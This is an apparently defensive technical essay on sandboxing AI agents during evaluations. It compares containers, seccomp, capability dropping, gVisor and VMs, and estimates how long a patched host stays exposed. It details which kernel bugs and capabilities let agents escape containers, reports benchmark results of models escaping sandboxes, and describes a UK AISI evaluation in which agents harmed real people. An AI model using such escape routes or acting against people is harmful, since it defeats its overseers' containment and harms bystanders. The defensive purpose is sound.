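The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a hypervisor as the minimum for separating workloads, in guidance that Marchand and colleagues cite. Press accounts of its newer advice on AI agents describe a scale rather than a single minimum. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a scale for compute isolation that runs from an agent that shares a machine with other workloads without any separation to an agent on dedicated hardware. The NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept, then choose their controls.

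The two pieces of advice are compatible if the hypervisor minimum applies to code that might attack its host, and organisations use weaker isolation only for agents they have good reason to consider low-risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the newer advice dates from August 20, 2026, and formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

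Other organisations also match the isolation to the risk. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for coding agents but does not make it mandatory. UK AISI offers Docker and Kubernetes sandboxes for general use and a VM sandbox for high-risk evaluations. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, covers "higher-risk testing", which includes tests where an agent can execute code or where developers have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. Most agent evaluations meet that definition, so an evaluator still has to distinguish between them by risk.

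### What each hardening measure stops

*Chapter 7* of The containerd Book explains that an operator can adjust each of a container's protections separately. Each protection blocks access to different bugs. In *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers*, Frazelle also argues for more than one layer, although she wrote Docker's default seccomp filter.

Patching is the only measure that removes a bug, but a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which interrupts every evaluation on the host. Operators sometimes have to patch and restart anyway. For example, Qualys used Claude Mythos Preview to find a nine-year-old race condition in XFS, a common Linux file system. Callahan reports in *RefluXFS* that standard hardening doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting it. A host that doesn't use XFS is presumably safe, but an operator can't disable XFS on a host that runs on it.

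Many operators leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for years. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026), a government alert from June, warns that attackers were using CVE-2022-0492 to escape containers four years after developers had fixed it.

Container software needs patches too. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a runc bug that let attackers bypass security module checks and then crash the host or escape to it. A bug in containerd, another program for managing containers, could make a container run as root even when the operator had set it to run as an ordinary user, which is the setting Gravi recommends most strongly. SecureWorld's *The containerd Bug that Broke Kubernetes' runAsNonRoot Promise* advises operators to check which user the process is actually running as, because the configuration file shows only what they asked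 for.

Withholding a single capability can make a serious kernel bug unreachable. XBOW's AI system found CVE-2026-72018 in networking code for IBM mainframes. The mainframe hardware blocks writes past the end of the receiving area of memory, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail*, the software that imitates this hardware on ordinary computers lacked that check. Human reviewers had thought the resulting write was too weak to matter because XBOW had only 16 bytes to work with, but XBOW's system used it to become root.

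An attacker needs the capability to administer the whole machine's network to exploit CVE-2026-72018. An agent in a default container lacks this capability, so it can't use the bug even if the host is unpatched. Creating a user namespace shouldn't help the agent, because the capability would apply only inside that namespace. But an evaluator might grant the capability so that an agent can set up firewalls in a simulated network, which would expose the host if it lacks the July 2026 patch. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting up the network before the agent starts.

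By default, Docker grants containers the capability to send raw network packets. Gravi points out that the ping command, the usual reason for granting it, no longer needs it on most modern systems. Calif lists it as the only capability an attacker needed to exploit CVE-2025-38617, a 20-year-old networking bug that allowed container escape. Most evaluations can drop the capability without losing anything they need.

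Seccomp works best when a risky feature has its own system calls and few programs need it. Google restricted io_uring, an interface that 60% of one year's exploit submissions had used, and this also protected it against io_uring bugs that nobody had found yet. The restriction probably reduced risk by less than 60%, because exploit writers who can't use io_uring look for other bugs.

An operator can make a much stricter filter for a web server than for an agent. A web server makes roughly the same system calls every day, so the operator can record them and block the rest. An agent chooses its own commands and may install a compiler or a database halfway through a task, so a very strict filter would cause failures unrelated to the agent's skill. Gravi offers some encouraging evidence for the default filter. Frazelle ran a public contest for years in which people tried to escape from a container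 that used her filter, and as far as Gravi knows, nobody succeeded. However, a working kernel exploit is valuable, so few people would have wanted to reveal one in a contest.

Stopping processes from creating user namespaces blocks bugs that an attacker can reach only with administrator rights in a namespace. One example is CVE-2026-53264, a bug in the code that schedules network traffic. STAR Labs' exploit had to create a user namespace to get the network-administration capability. Docker's default filter blocks this step, but on Kubernetes the operator may have to block it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that the researcher, Lee Jia Jie, found the bug with AI help during an internship, while working on the Linux kernel for the first time.

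Some operators instead use rootless containers, which an ordinary user starts inside a user namespace. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reports a test of Copy Fail in such a container, where the kernel blocked the step to root. This protects the host from one version of the attack, but the exploit can still alter cached files that other containers read.

Removing unused kernel modules stops an agent from reaching any bugs in their code, including those nobody has found. When Copy Fail appeared, Bugcrowd advised operators to patch within 24 hours if untrusted code could reach the bug, or to block the faulty module and add a seccomp rule immediately. Operators who had already blocked the interface could patch on their normal schedule. An evaluation host needs few modules beyond those for its disks, file system and network, so the evaluator can remove more than most operators can. Removal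 doesn't work for code built into the kernel, or for features such as Unix sockets that nearly every program uses. OpenAI's agents still found 21 root exploits on a kernel that had much less code to attack.

### How long a patched host stays exposed

Even a careful operator takes time to patch. Suppose researchers disclose ten kernel bugs a year that an agent could exploit from a hardened container, and the host stays exposed to each for 14 days. The average number of these bugs unpatched at any moment is then 10 × 14 / 365, or 0.38. If the disclosures come at random, the host is exposed to at least one bug 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%, of the time.

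| Time until the host has the patch | Exposure with ten usable bugs a year | Exposure with five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5% | 3% |
| 14 days | 32% | 17% |
| 48 days | 73% | 48% |

These inputs are illustrative. UW–Madison's tracker lists nine bugs with public exploits up to July 2026, but Docker's defaults should block several of them. An estimate of ten bugs a year may therefore be too high for a well-configured Docker host and too low for a Kubernetes cluster without seccomp filters.

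The 48-day row comes from a real delay. Kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-80521 on August 6, 2026, but The Hacker News reported on September 23 that Ubuntu had not shipped the patch for three of its long-term releases, even though a public exploit existed. An operator on those releases who installed every Ubuntu update the day it arrived would still have been exposed.

Exposure can also begin before the official announcement. Once a fix is in the kernel's public source code, an agent that can compare two versions of the code could use the fix to find the vulnerability. Developers patched CVE-2026-72018 in July, for example, but OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) dates the public record to August 15.

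Disclosures also tend to come in clusters rather than at random. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia became public on April 29, May 7 and May 13. With a 14-day delay for each, a host would have been exposed continuously from April 29 to May 27. Clustering reduces the total time exposed because the periods overlap, but it creates long stretches in which the host is never safe.

Unlike most operators, evaluators can stop running agents until the host is patched, which nearly removes the exposure to disclosed bugs. But pausing for every bug in the 14-day example would leave them idle for almost a third of the year, and running the agents in VMs would probably cost less.

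All these figures leave out undisclosed bugs. More than half of the 948 kernel bugs that OpenAI's agents exploited in October 2026 had no fix and no public discussion when OpenAI finished its analysis. Patching doesn't protect against those, and a strong agent may be able to find one itself.

### Why counts of kernel vulnerabilities mislead

Depthfirst supports its case with its count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by about September. Ten usable bugs would be less than 0.2% of those.

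The count is so large mainly because the kernel's developers began issuing their own CVE numbers in 2024, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security. NanoVMs, another company that sells an alternative to containers, noticed the count jump after this change. Many of these bugs are in drivers for hardware that a server doesn't have. Others can only crash the machine, or need a capability that containers lack.

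A severity rating describes a bug in general, not the risk it poses to a particular host. OSV lists CVE-2026-72018 at 7.8 out of 10 (high), while Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates it medium. An agent in a default container can't use the bug, but an agent with the required capability might be able to use it to take control of the host. An evaluator learns more from checking which bugs are reachable from inside the container than from the rating. Finding few would not prove that the host is safe, because there may be others that haven't been disclosed.

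### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, is a compromise between a container and a VM. It is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work for the container. When a command in the container asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it with its own code. It asks the host's kernel only for a limited set of basic operations. Mirantis calls it an application kernel and says it can often replace the default container runtime without other changes.

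gVisor protects the host because the agent's system calls no longer go straight to the host's kernel. If the agent tries to exploit a Linux bug, its request reaches gVisor's code, which does not contain that bug. The agent would have to take over gVisor first and then probably find a second bug in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. Bugcrowd lists gVisor as unaffected by Copy Fail. Its explanation, that gVisor shares no host kernel, isn't quite right, since gVisor still runs on that kernel but exposes far less of it.

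gVisor has bugs of its own. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that its developers generally give a CVE number only to problems that let code cross the sandbox boundary. That is a far stricter rule than the Linux kernel's, so comparing the two projects' CVE counts would make gVisor look safer than it is.

gVisor's main drawback is that intercepting system calls takes time, which slows down work that makes many of them, such as installing packages or compiling a large project. Long calculations run at nearly full speed. gVisor also doesn't reproduce every Linux feature, so some programs fail or behave differently. This could lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its skill, so an evaluator should first check that the reference solutions still work. However, gVisor can run on cloud machines that don't support nested virtualisation.

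gVisor cannot replace the vulnerable kernel in a kernel-exploit task. It accepts the same system calls as Linux but handles them with different code, so neither the intended bug nor the memory layout that an exploit depends on is there. An agent that broke out of gVisor would have shown a different skill. An evaluator could still use gVisor for the container in which the agent writes its exploit, while the target runs in a VM.

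akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, prefers to combine gVisor with Kubernetes, network controls and constant monitoring for cybersecurity evaluations, but thinks that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine.

### How to choose

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The likelihood of an escape depends mostly on the agent's skill and safeguards, while the damage depends on which secrets are on the host and what else is running there.

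Evaluators can estimate an agent's skill by running it on SandboxEscapeBench with at least as many tokens as the real evaluation allows. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported that in the benchmark's first results, models that couldn't exploit kernels could still escape from badly configured containers. For these models, checking the configuration matters more than adding a separate kernel. Claude Mythos Preview solved every kernel task at least once, so evaluators should assume that a model like it can use any public bug the host still has.

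Safeguards make an escape attempt less likely, but evaluators often remove them. UK AISI says it is common practice to disable the model provider's cybersecurity filters to find out the most a model can do. It had disabled them, and allowed internet access, in an evaluation where agents took action against real people without escaping their sandbox. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work in October. With the filters off, the evaluator can't count on the model to refuse, so the isolation has to be strong enough without them. The NCSC advises against relying on the filters alone even when they are on.

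Whether a container is enough can depend more on what else runs on the host than on the agent. If the container has a disposable machine to itself, an escape ruins one attempt. On a shared machine, an escape puts every run in doubt, and if the machine also serves another project, it may harm people who never agreed to the risk. Putting each project on its own host is a cheap improvement, even for evaluators who keep using containers.

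Secrets are often the easiest problem to fix. NVIDIA recommends keeping them out of the agent's reach and adding them to requests only when needed. For example, a small program on a different machine can attach the key for a paid service after a request has left the sandbox. If the program runs on the same host as the sandbox, an agent that escapes can take the key.

A patched container with Docker's defaults and Gravi's settings is reasonable for testing whether a mid-level model can fix bugs in Python programs, provided the model's filters are on, the host runs only this test, and the harness and its keys are elsewhere. If a much stronger model takes the same test, or the host has to run dozens of agents at once, gVisor or a VM is the better choice. If the task is to attack a web application with the model's filters off, the evaluator should use a VM and restrict the network, even though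 the application would run well in a container.

Many evaluations are harder to classify, especially with a new model whose skill nobody has measured. A VM adds little to the cost, so it makes sense to start such a model in a VM and move it to containers only if tests show that it can't escape them.
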